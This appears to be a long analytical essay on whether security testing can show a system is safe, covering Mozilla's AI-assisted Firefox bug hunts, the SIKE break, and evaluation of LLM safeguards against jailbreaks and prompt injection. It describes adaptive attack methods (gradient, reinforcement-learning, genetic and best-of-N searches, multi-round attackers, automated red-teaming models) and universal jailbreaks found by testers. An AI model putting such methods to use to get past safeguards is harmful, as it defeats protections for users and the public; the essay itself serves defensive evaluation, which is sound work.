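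Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. These ratings contradict Buntz, who describes nearly all of the bugs as lower-severity issues because only three received their own entries, known as CVEs, in the public register of vulnerabilities. Counting CVEs understates the number of bugs fixed, because Mozilla at the time grouped the memory bugs it found internally. Three of the 41 CVEs for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs between them.

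Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs with certain symptoms, such as the use of memory the program has already released, and assumes that an attacker with enough effort could exploit them. It usually doesn't build the exploit to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to break into a computer. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, so attackers generally have to combine several bugs to break into the computer. Many of the bugs Mozilla described were ways out of the sandbox, which only help an attacker who already controls the process inside it.

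The reports were reliable. Techzine's *Mozilla* explains that the model writes and runs its own test cases, and that a crash in a special build of Firefox is strong evidence of a memory bug. A second model then reviews the findings before security staff see them.

However, the jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the two models alone, because the search method and effort also changed. Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own system for assigning files to many copies of a model at once. Mozilla reports that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of new vulnerabilities with this system.

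### Why Mozilla thinks the bugs will run out

Mozilla concluded from these results that defenders can win. An attacker needs only one bug, and a browser is too large for defenders to check everything by hand. Elite researchers can reason through the code to find bugs that fuzzers miss, and an attacker could pay for months of such work to find one. If a machine can find everything those researchers can, defenders can do the same work cheaply across the whole browser.

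Mozilla had found no category or complexity of bug that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't, and it hadn't seen the model find anything that an elite researcher couldn't have found. It doubted that future models would reveal entirely new forms of vulnerability, because programmers divided Firefox into modules so that people could reason about them. It concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would finally be able to find them all. Two weeks later, it said that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

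Any one version of Firefox contains a finite number of bugs, but users keep updating. Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September 2026, and new code brings new bugs.

Suppose a browser contains 2,000 bugs. Each month, programmers add 20 and testers find 1 percent of the existing bugs, which is also 20, so the total stays at 2,000. The testers then get a better searcher, which finds 20 percent of the existing bugs each month. It finds 400 in the first month, about 120 in the seventh and 46 in the thirteenth. Eventually it finds 20 a month again, because it can't keep finding more bugs than programmers add, but by then the browser contains only 100.

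This is roughly what Mozilla hopes for, and it would be a large improvement even though the bugs never run out. It also means the monthly count is a poor guide to how many bugs remain. A count of 20 a month could come from a weak searcher and a browser with 2,000 bugs, or from a strong searcher and a browser with 100. Mozilla also planned to scan changes as programmers submit them, so fewer new bugs would reach users.

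Repairs can also add bugs. If one repair in ten introduces a new bug, 423 repairs add about 42 bugs, and repairing those adds about four more, so fixing everything takes about 470 repairs instead of 423. The repairs would never end only if each one added at least one new bug on average, which is hard to believe of a browser maintained by experienced programmers.

More seriously, repairs show attackers where to look. Changes to Firefox appear in its public code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave the openly available model GLM 5.3 access to these changes and asked it to attack the version that people were still using. According to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model succeeded against all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. A similar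 attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000.

Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla now plans to stagger the release of some fixes, so that clues to flaws in one layer of defence and the next are less likely to be public at the same time. A defender who wants to eliminate all the bugs therefore has to deliver fixes quickly as well as find the bugs.

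### Bugs that the scans missed

The Epoch AI test also casts doubt on Mozilla's assumption that its searchers will find whatever an attacker would. GLM 5.3 escaped the sandbox using an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, about six months after the 271 repairs. The flaw may have been recent, but it had been in every release for at least five weeks.

In a clearer case, the outside firm Nebula Security found a high-severity flaw in the part of Firefox that turns JavaScript into machine code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Show a Single Malicious Webpage Visit Can Compromise Tor Browser* (2026) traced the flaw to a change made for Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed the flaw in version 151.0.3, so it must have been in the code during both the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview searches. It was also in the JavaScript engine, where Anthropic's researchers had started looking.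 Perhaps neither model examined the right file, since Mozilla was directing its scans at selected files and functions, but an attacker could have exploited the flaw either way.

Mozilla's evidence was that the model could find every kind of bug, but a search could still miss individual bugs. Suppose a browser has 1,000 bugs and a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. It would miss about 100. If those misses were due to chance, an attacker who ran the same search again would find about 90 of them, without needing a better model than the defender's.

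Attackers may also have a better method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work at Arizona State University on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students used as their benchmark the 479 vulnerabilities that a newspaper reported Mythos had found there. With older GPT models, they found around 300. When they organised the models' work more like Mythos's, they found around 600, and after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000. The team was finding vulnerabilities faster than it could write them up, so the maintainers probably hadn't confirmed all of them. Still, if the team had stopped at 300 because the models were finding nothing more, that result would mainly have reflected how it was using them.

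### Firefox after April

If Mythos Preview had found most of the bugs in Firefox, the number of fixes should have fallen sharply by the autumn. It seems to have fallen somewhat, but Mozilla has changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer, two members of the Firefox security team, explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that each memory bug found internally now gets its own CVE entry. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. They also say that many recent releases contained more security fixes, but they give no monthly totals.

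| Period or release | Security fixes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, average month | 21.5 | bugs |
| February and March 2026, each | 60 to 70 | bugs |
| April 2026 | 423 | bugs |
| Firefox 159, October 27 | 167 | CVE entries, mostly one per bug |
| Firefox 160, November 10 | 100 or more | fixes |
| Firefox 161, November 24 | 110 | vulnerabilities |

The autumn figures come from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules*. The releases are two weeks apart, so comparing one of them with a whole month is misleading. Together, the three releases contain at least 377 fixes in six weeks, or about 270 a month, not counting smaller updates in between. They list each bug separately, which is closer to April's way of counting than to the older CVE totals, though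 the match isn't exact.

So the rate was probably lower in the autumn than in April, but still more than ten times the 2025 average. Without totals for May to September, we can't tell whether it declined steadily or fell and rose again. The vulnerabilities were about as severe as in April. Mozilla rated 65 percent of those in Firefox 159 as high severity, compared with 66 percent of the 271 in April.

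Some of the autumn findings came from a searcher that hadn't appeared in the spring. Tamindir reports that the list for Firefox 159 credits 34 vulnerabilities to Codex Security, an OpenAI program that looks for security flaws, and another seven to an OpenAI researcher. All 41 were high severity. The list for Firefox 158, two weeks earlier, credited nine to the same researcher and none to Codex Security. Most of the 34 were probably already there by then and were listed later because a new searcher had started reporting. Programmers are unlikely to have introduced them all in two weeks.

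### Will discovery slow down?

Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, thinks the number of new discoveries might eventually fall. AI could work through the backlog of old software, which people never could, and developers could check new programs with the same tools before releasing them. After that, only improved models would find new vulnerabilities. He admits this may be too optimistic, and his figures show no decline yet. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July.

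Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, is more struck by the acceleration. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, he quotes a comment that 3 percent of all critical software bugs in recorded history had been found in the previous month, and that the year would add about 100,000 bugs to the all-time total. He agrees that it is "a new world", but doesn't say where the numbers come from. A reader replied under the post that the bugs had probably been there all along and that people were now closing them faster than ever.

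These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a successful clean-up would also begin with a surge in discoveries. Knowing the bugs' ages would help to tell whether the clean-up is working. If most of the bugs found are old, and fewer of them turn up over time while the same searchers keep working, the backlog is shrinking. If most are new, programmers are creating bugs about as fast as the tools can find them. If every improvement to a model or method leads to the discovery of more old bugs, Anscombe's exception is the normal case, and the decline may be a long way off.

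Mozilla itself also cautions that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

### An encryption scheme that nobody could break

In cryptography, a single new idea can have the same effect as searching through a large amount of code. SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key and was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was based on a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo, and its designers entered it in a NIST competition in 2017. Researchers attacked it in public for years, and Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a version with deliberately small keys. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the competition's fourth round.

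Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. SIKE is built on the SIDH key exchange, and their program recovered a key for SIKE's smallest standard setting in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

SIKE's security depended on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each computer's secret key was an isogeny from a known curve to a second curve, and the computer published the second curve. Finding the isogeny from the two curves alone appeared to require an enormous search. But for two computers to arrive at a shared key, each also had to publish where its isogeny sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined these points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which let them guess a small part of the secret key, check the guess, and move on to the next part. The saving was similar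 to that of checking a ten-digit code one digit at a time, which takes at most 100 guesses instead of ten billion.

The earlier failures to break SIKE showed that it resisted the attacks known at the time. Researchers had worked out how much computing the best of those attacks would take, and the designers had chosen keys long enough to make them infeasible. Those calculations were still correct after July 2022, but they didn't apply to an attack that used the published points differently. Christophe Petit had given some warning in 2017, when he showed that such points could help break certain variants of the scheme, although not SIKE itself.

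The attack that broke SIKE worked on essentially every key, unlike the weaknesses in Firefox, which were rare cases in an enormous space. Testers could have tried the older attacks on a million keys, recorded no failures and used the rule of three to calculate a very low failure rate, which would have been accurate for those attacks.

Long scrutiny is still worth something. The RSA encryption method dates from 1977 and is still in use, though its keys have grown longer as attacks and computers have improved. But Littlewood and Strigini's result is a sensible caution. For someone with no prior opinion, eleven years without a break would justify only an even chance of another eleven, which is not much to rely on for secrets that have to last for decades.

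### Convergence relative to a searcher

In both cases, known methods were finding little that was new, or finding it at a slow and steady rate, and then a different searcher found a great deal. Convergence therefore depends on both the system and the searcher. Reporting that a particular fuzzer ran on a particular version for three months and found nothing new in the last two is more informative than reporting that "testing has converged", because a reader needs to know which searcher was used to judge whether an attacker would do better.

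Developers can get some idea of how far to trust a plateau by keeping the version of the software on which it occurred. When a stronger searcher becomes available, they can run it on that version and count the bugs it finds that the earlier searcher missed. Using the old version keeps bugs that programmers added later out of the count. This test can't show what a still stronger searcher would find, but a team that later found hundreds of serious bugs missed at each of its last three plateaus should not put much trust in the fourth.

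Making a whole class of attack impossible also helps, because defenders then don't have to find each bug in that class before attackers do. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged process, so Mozilla froze those objects by default. In its records of the AI scans, Mozilla saw many attempts to use this route, all of which failed.

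### Finite defects in a language model

Mozilla's argument works as well as it does because a browser bug is in particular lines of code. A programmer can change those lines, add a test that would fail if the bug returned, and leave most of the program alone, so each repair usually leaves the browser with one fewer bug.

The same numerical weights produce all of a language model's answers, so developers can't repair it by changing one faulty line. Training it to refuse one dangerous request may make another succeed, just as retraining a filter can. It seems safe to assume that each repair to Firefox adds less than one new failure on average, but developers would have to establish this for a language model by testing.

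It isn't clear what counts as one failure. If a disguised harmful request gets past a model's safeguards, the failure might be that one prompt, every rewording of it, or the model's general weakness to disguised requests. Even if only finitely many prompts cause failures, that is no reason to expect anyone could find and repair them all.

Training can also help the developer, because a model trained on a few examples of an attack may learn to resist many that nobody has tried, whereas repairing one software bug seldom fixes a hundred others. But it is hard to know how far the improvement extends. Even against the Amazon technique, Anthropic's new classifier was 99 percent effective, while a repaired browser bug normally can't be exploited at all.

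Mozilla expects no entirely new kinds of bug in Firefox because people designed it in parts that they could reason about. Of the argument's assumptions, this one applies least well to language models. Nobody designed a model's weights that way, and researchers can explain only fragments of what the weights do. The argument still applies to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that checks a user's permissions or passes each answer to a filter. Developers can hope to find the bugs in that code and remove them one by one.

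## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The company in the example has saved its 10,000 attack prompts and can rerun them on every new version of its filter. The share that succeeds shows how the filter handles those prompts on average. But someone who wants dangerous help needs only one prompt that works, and can use each refusal to choose the next attempt.

Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on attack x. Over a fixed set of n attacks, the average failure rate is

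A = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Now take a class of attackers, such as members of the public with no inside access, and give each of them the same attempt budget. Let s(a) be the probability that attacker a causes a failure within that budget. The worst-case rate is the highest value that any attacker in the class can reach:

W = max s(a)

A low value of A puts no upper limit on W. Suppose a filter blocks only exact copies of the 10,000 saved prompts. Then A is zero, but anyone who writes a new prompt succeeds, so W is 100 percent. Real filters generalise much better than that, but A doesn't show how much better. A can also be low when the set contains an attack that always works. If one of the 10,000 prompts always succeeds and the others never do, A is only 0.01 percent.

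Searching for attacks gives a lower limit on W, the highest success rate of any attacker in the class. If testers build an attacker in the class that succeeds 30 percent of the time, W is at least 30 percent, but another attacker in the class might reach 90 percent. If the testers' best attacker never succeeds, the lower limit is zero, which they already knew. An upper limit requires an argument that covers every attacker in the class, such as a proof or a check of every move an attacker could make.

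Even the lower limit can be too high by luck. Suppose testers try 20 attackers on 50 goals each, and every attacker has a true success rate of 10 percent. The luckiest attacker will typically reach about nine of its 50 goals, or 18 percent. Testers can correct for this by running the top-scoring attacker again on new goals.

How close a search gets to W depends on the problem. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares language models with the image classifiers that researchers attacked in the previous decade. Those researchers usually allowed an attacker to change each pixel only slightly. They could calculate which changes would do the most damage, so their programs consistently found worst-case attacks, and for some defences they could prove an upper limit on W. With a language model, an attacker may send any text, and no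 formula defines a harmful answer. These conditions make automated search much less reliable, so W may be far above the highest rate anyone has measured.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how large this gap can be, using 12 recent defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads for its user, such as an email or a web page.

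All the attackers in the study followed the same loop. They proposed some attacks, watched how the system responded, scored the results and used the scores to choose the next attacks. There were four versions of this loop:

- A gradient method used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked.
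- A genetic search kept the most promising attacks and had a language model alter them.
- More than 500 people competed online to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest rates they reported for the automated methods.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
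| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the first two defences, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the system performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. An attacker may have made many tries before each success, so none of these figures is a rate per attempt.

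Attackers did better against the MELON defence when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the system a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the system repeats any of its actions. Attackers' searches succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attackers knew nothing about this check, and 95 percent of the time when they had full knowledge of it. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence works, because designs tend to leak.

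People did even better than the programs. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the genetic search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who had relied on the program alone would therefore have missed attacks that people could find. Because the comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the program.

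Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When they attacked the filters, they also let the search use each filter's confidence score for detecting an attack, which a commercial service might hide. They say they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was. Their results are strong evidence against the original near-zero claims, but weak evidence about how hard an attack would be for an ordinary criminal.

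### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured more directly what an attacker gains from seeing the defender's answers. Its benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, contains 21 scenarios. In each, a language model does a task, such as assessing a research paper or drafting replies to customers, while a second model controls part of the text the first one reads. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, but the defending model starts afresh each round. A program checks whether the defender has broken a specific rule, for example by revealing a password.

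Three models each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether. The unit in this table is the battle, which counts as a success for the attacker if at least one round succeeded.

| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the full text of July 2026. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent after 15 rounds. In either version, someone who scored only the first round would have found the three models almost perfectly secure. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so an attacker who continued past that round would probably succeed more often.

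Some of the increase comes from having more tries. To separate this from learning, the researchers compared two attackers on three scenarios, each with up to 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while the one that couldn't see them succeeded in none. The experiment was small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

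The gap between the first and fifteenth rounds may be smaller in other settings, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development to favour ones where attacks could succeed over several rounds. This makes the benchmark good for studying adaptation, but its results probably overstate how misleading first-round tests are in general.

Failure rates also vary widely between scenarios, which the averages in the table don't show. In one scenario, the defender had to keep a password secret. When the researchers repeated it with more battles, Opus failed in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. In another, the attacker invented an official-looking change to a reviewer's score, and Gemini failed in 26 of 60 battles while Opus failed in none. An attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the defender's weakest one. Against Opus, that attacker would succeed about 50 percent of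 the time, compared with the average of 7.9 percent.

The success rate also depends on the threat model. In a separate comparison on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57 percent of battles when the defender kept no history of earlier rounds, and in 31 percent when it kept the conversation history. A service that lets attackers open a new conversation after every refusal therefore can't rely on the 31 percent figure.

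### How a test set loses its value

Attacks tend to work best on the system they were developed against. Jain and colleagues saved the attacker's inputs from 62 successful battles and ran them again. The inputs succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the same model, but in only 12 percent against the other two models. Testers like fixed sets of attacks because they can compare scores across systems, but a new model can do well on a set of old attacks just because people found those attacks on other models.

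Attackers' adaptation affects comparisons between a new model and its predecessors. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra refuses more often than two earlier models on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores are expected because the attacks were written to defeat earlier models. Astra may well be more robust, but this set gives it an advantage.

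Once a test set is public, developers can also train on it. A model may then learn to resist that kind of attack in general, or only to recognise the examples. Either way it refuses the listed prompts, so the score doesn't show which it has learned.

Developers can tune a defence to a test set without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose the company builds 50 versions of its filter, each of which would miss 5 percent of fresh attacks, and tests them all on the same 100 published attacks. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one misses no more than one attack. The company can then truthfully report a failure rate of 1 percent or less for a filter whose real rate is 5 percent.

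A similar problem arises when a model judges the results. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence uses the same judge as the test and blocks every answer that the judge labels harmful. The defence then gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge mislabels some answers.

One remedy is to keep some attackers out of training. OpenAI took half of the prompts in Astra's fixed set from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that were kept out of training and differed considerably from the ones used in it. Astra passed those tests only if it resisted every attempt in a given budget. This measure is much closer to W than an average over a list is. But OpenAI chose the attackers, so the result is still a lower limit on what outsiders could do.

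A test set eventually becomes too easy to be useful. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. On a newer test with instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. That is a substantial improvement on the attacks in the test, cutting failures by a factor of about 18. But the resistance rate is an average over queries, so it doesn't rule out an attack that works nearly every time.

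### Hours, bounties and public challenges

If nobody can calculate W, testers can at least report how hard they had to search before they found an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this in hours of expert work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system that worked across requests for help with biological misuse, while the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

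A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 gave a similar figure. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had specified. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards.

Each of these times comes from a single search, so luck can affect it a lot. If experts had the same chance of success in every minute, a seven-hour search would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. On the same assumption, the ratio between the two systems, which AISI puts at about 40, could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1,600. Experts learn as they work, so their times probably vary less than this. The need for a new jailbreak is also good evidence that the second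 system was harder to break, but the factor of 40 is only a rough estimate.

The figure also does not apply to AI systems in general. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes for some companies' models to five hours for others. AISI also found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, even on the same model. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found that differences in general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

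Companies can offer prizes to increase the effort people put into finding attacks. Anthropic did this with a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send and what the model answers. It reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking the prototype over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, the rule of three would imply that such people need at least about 1,000 hours on average to find one.

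In February 2025, Anthropic held an eight-level public challenge to break a newer version that blocked fewer legitimate requests. After an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they also found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

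So 3,000 unsuccessful hours by one group did not mean that the next group would fail, although changes between versions make it impossible to say how much of the difference in results was due to the searchers. An amateur's hour is not equivalent to a specialist's, and a hundred people who try the same idea contribute little more than one. Bounty hunters may also stop early if the prize is small, or keep a discovery to themselves if it is worth more elsewhere.

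Computing time is a weak measure for the same reason. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That was a large effort, but the hours don't measure how likely the search was to find what another attacker would find. OpenAI could learn more about this by running the same search on an old model with known jailbreaks and counting how many it rediscovers.

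### The case for making attacks expensive

Nasr and colleagues consider a defence weak if a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is enough to overcome it. Many developers would call this standard too strict, because most real attackers don't have such a cluster or the skill to use one. A safeguard that stops nearly everyone could prevent a great deal of harm even if specialists can always get past it.

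There are good reasons to think that safeguards are useful even if an expert can break them. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop the jailbreak its expert found. It also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare before the same abilities become easy to obtain elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

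OpenAI adds that severe harm usually takes a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at several of them. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Three safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attacks let through one attack in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if any attack that passes the first also passes the others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks still succeeded when the researchers combined several filters.

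Sharing also lowers the cost of an attack, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for others to use for free. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and the developer blocks it after 14 days. An attacker working alone pays $1,000 for each day of access. If 1,000 people use the jailbreak, the average cost falls to $1 per person per day. A developer can therefore raise the cost of attacks by detecting and blocking jailbreaks quickly, as well as by making them harder to find.

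To support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, a developer would need people who resemble the attackers in its threat model to search for one. If the claim is that novices can't break the system, novices have to try, using whatever public tools and instructions are available to them. Several teams should work separately, because luck could make one team unusually fast or slow. The attack should also produce a useful answer. AISI checks this, and found that answers obtained with its jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

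The developer also has to count the time spent by teams that failed. Suppose ten teams each have 40 hours. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and the other seven use all their time without succeeding. The successful teams averaged 20 hours. But all ten teams together spent 340 hours on three successes, or about 113 hours per success, which is a fairer estimate of what a typical team would need. If attackers share what they find, though, the first success matters most, and it took 10 hours.

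### How automation lowers the cost

An attack that takes people a lot of effort can take them far less once a program does the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused a dangerous request, until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

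OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison tested attacks on GPT-5.1 that hid instructions in outside material. Less than a year earlier, people had beaten the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The two studies used different targets and groups of people, so they don't clearly show that automated attackers have overtaken human ones, but a developer can no longer assume that human testers will find the most attacks.

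Few attackers could build GPT-Red today, because OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw model into a usable product. But OpenAI notes in an article about its Atlas browser that this kind of automated attacker becomes more capable as its underlying model improves. AISI found that recent openly available models performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If skill at writing attacks spreads as quickly, attackers could soon have tools comparable to those that only the largest developers have now.

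Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour needs seven hours to break the company's filter, at a cost of $1,400. If someone then publishes a program that does the same overnight for $50 of computing time, the cost falls by a factor of 28 even though the filter hasn't changed. The program also removes the need for an expert, so people who couldn't afford or find one can now attack the filter.

Developers can use the same tools to strengthen their defences. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. But a developer can prepare this way only for attack methods it knows about or can discover. When a new method appears, the developer has to measure again how much effort an attack takes.

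## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who learns nothing between tries still gains by trying again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The company's 10,000 clean runs supported an upper limit of 0.03 percent on p. If the true rate is at that limit, an attacker who generates attempts the way the testers did has these chances:

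| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

The last row shows 95 percent because the company's limit is the failure rate at which 10,000 runs have only a 5 percent chance of all being clean. A clean test with only as many runs as the attacker has attempts therefore gives little assurance that the attacker will fail. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that.

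To hold this attacker to a 1 percent chance of success, the company needs a failure rate of about one in a million attempts. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 3 million test runs without a failure, which is 300 times the number of attempts the attacker can make.

### Goals of different difficulty

The formula describes one goal with one success rate. Published tests usually average over a list of goals, such as 100 harmful requests, and some goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose 10 of the 100 have a success rate of 50 percent per attempt and the other 90 have a rate of 0.01 percent. The average is about 5 percent. The table compares the share of goals an attacker can expect to reach with the share the formula gives for the average rate.

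| Attempts per goal | Goals reached | Formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.6% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 66.9% | practically 100% |

The average success rate overstates how many goals the attacker will reach, because nearly all the successes fall on the ten easy goals and a second success on the same goal adds nothing. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves this in general. The chance of missing a goal in all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which is a convex function of p when k is two or more. The average chance of missing a goal is therefore at least as large as the chance of missing a goal with the average p.

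For a defender, that error is on the cautious side. But the average understates the success of an attacker who wants one of the easy goals, because that attacker succeeds half the time on the first attempt. The plateau in the middle column between 10 and 100 attempts is also misleading, since 10,000 attempts reach 67 goals.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula also assumes that attempts on a goal are independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme violation of this in their own experiment on openly available models. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to give its most likely answer every time, so the hundred attempts were one attempt copied a hundred times. Nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the stored answers, because each one was genuine.

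The researchers made the model's answers random again and repeated the whole experiment. They now recommend counting how many different answers each goal produces. If 100 attempts give close to 100 different answers, the attempts were probably separate. A low count needs a closer look, but it doesn't always mean there was a mistake, because a filter that blocks everything sends the same refusal each time.

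Randomness in the defence also helps a repeat attacker. When a model draws its verdict at random, an attacker can resend a blocked request and hope for a different verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, the model judges a request and answers it in one go. In the second, a separate, non-random model does the judging. When they removed the randomness from the model under attack, Llama 3.1 8B, the number of goals reached in 100 attempts fell from 59 to 16 with the first defence, from 21 to 13 with the second, and from 96 to 83 with no defence. The difference between the two defences was clear on all three small models in the study but uncertain on a larger one.

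When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the standard statistical correction counts k attempts as k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones, where c is the correlation between any two attempts. This correctly gives how precisely the attempts measure an average rate, but not the chance that at least one succeeds. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this with two models of bug finding, in which the average success rate and the correlation are both 0.1. The correction counts 100 attempts as about nine, which would find 62 percent of the bugs, but the 100 attempts actually find 90.3 percent in one model and 52.6 percent in the other.

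### The power law and its exceptions

Since nobody can measure every goal's success rate exactly, researchers have looked for patterns in the combined results. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested 159 harmful requests, using a program to send up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. A request counted as broken once any version drew a harmful answer, and people reviewed the answers that an automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The share rose to 41 percent with 100 altered versions and 78 percent with 10,000.

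The researchers found that the share S of requests broken after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log S = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log S by the same factor. A curve through Sonnet's 41 and 78 percent has a factor of about 0.53, which gives 62 percent after 1,000 attempts and predicts 88 percent after 100,000.

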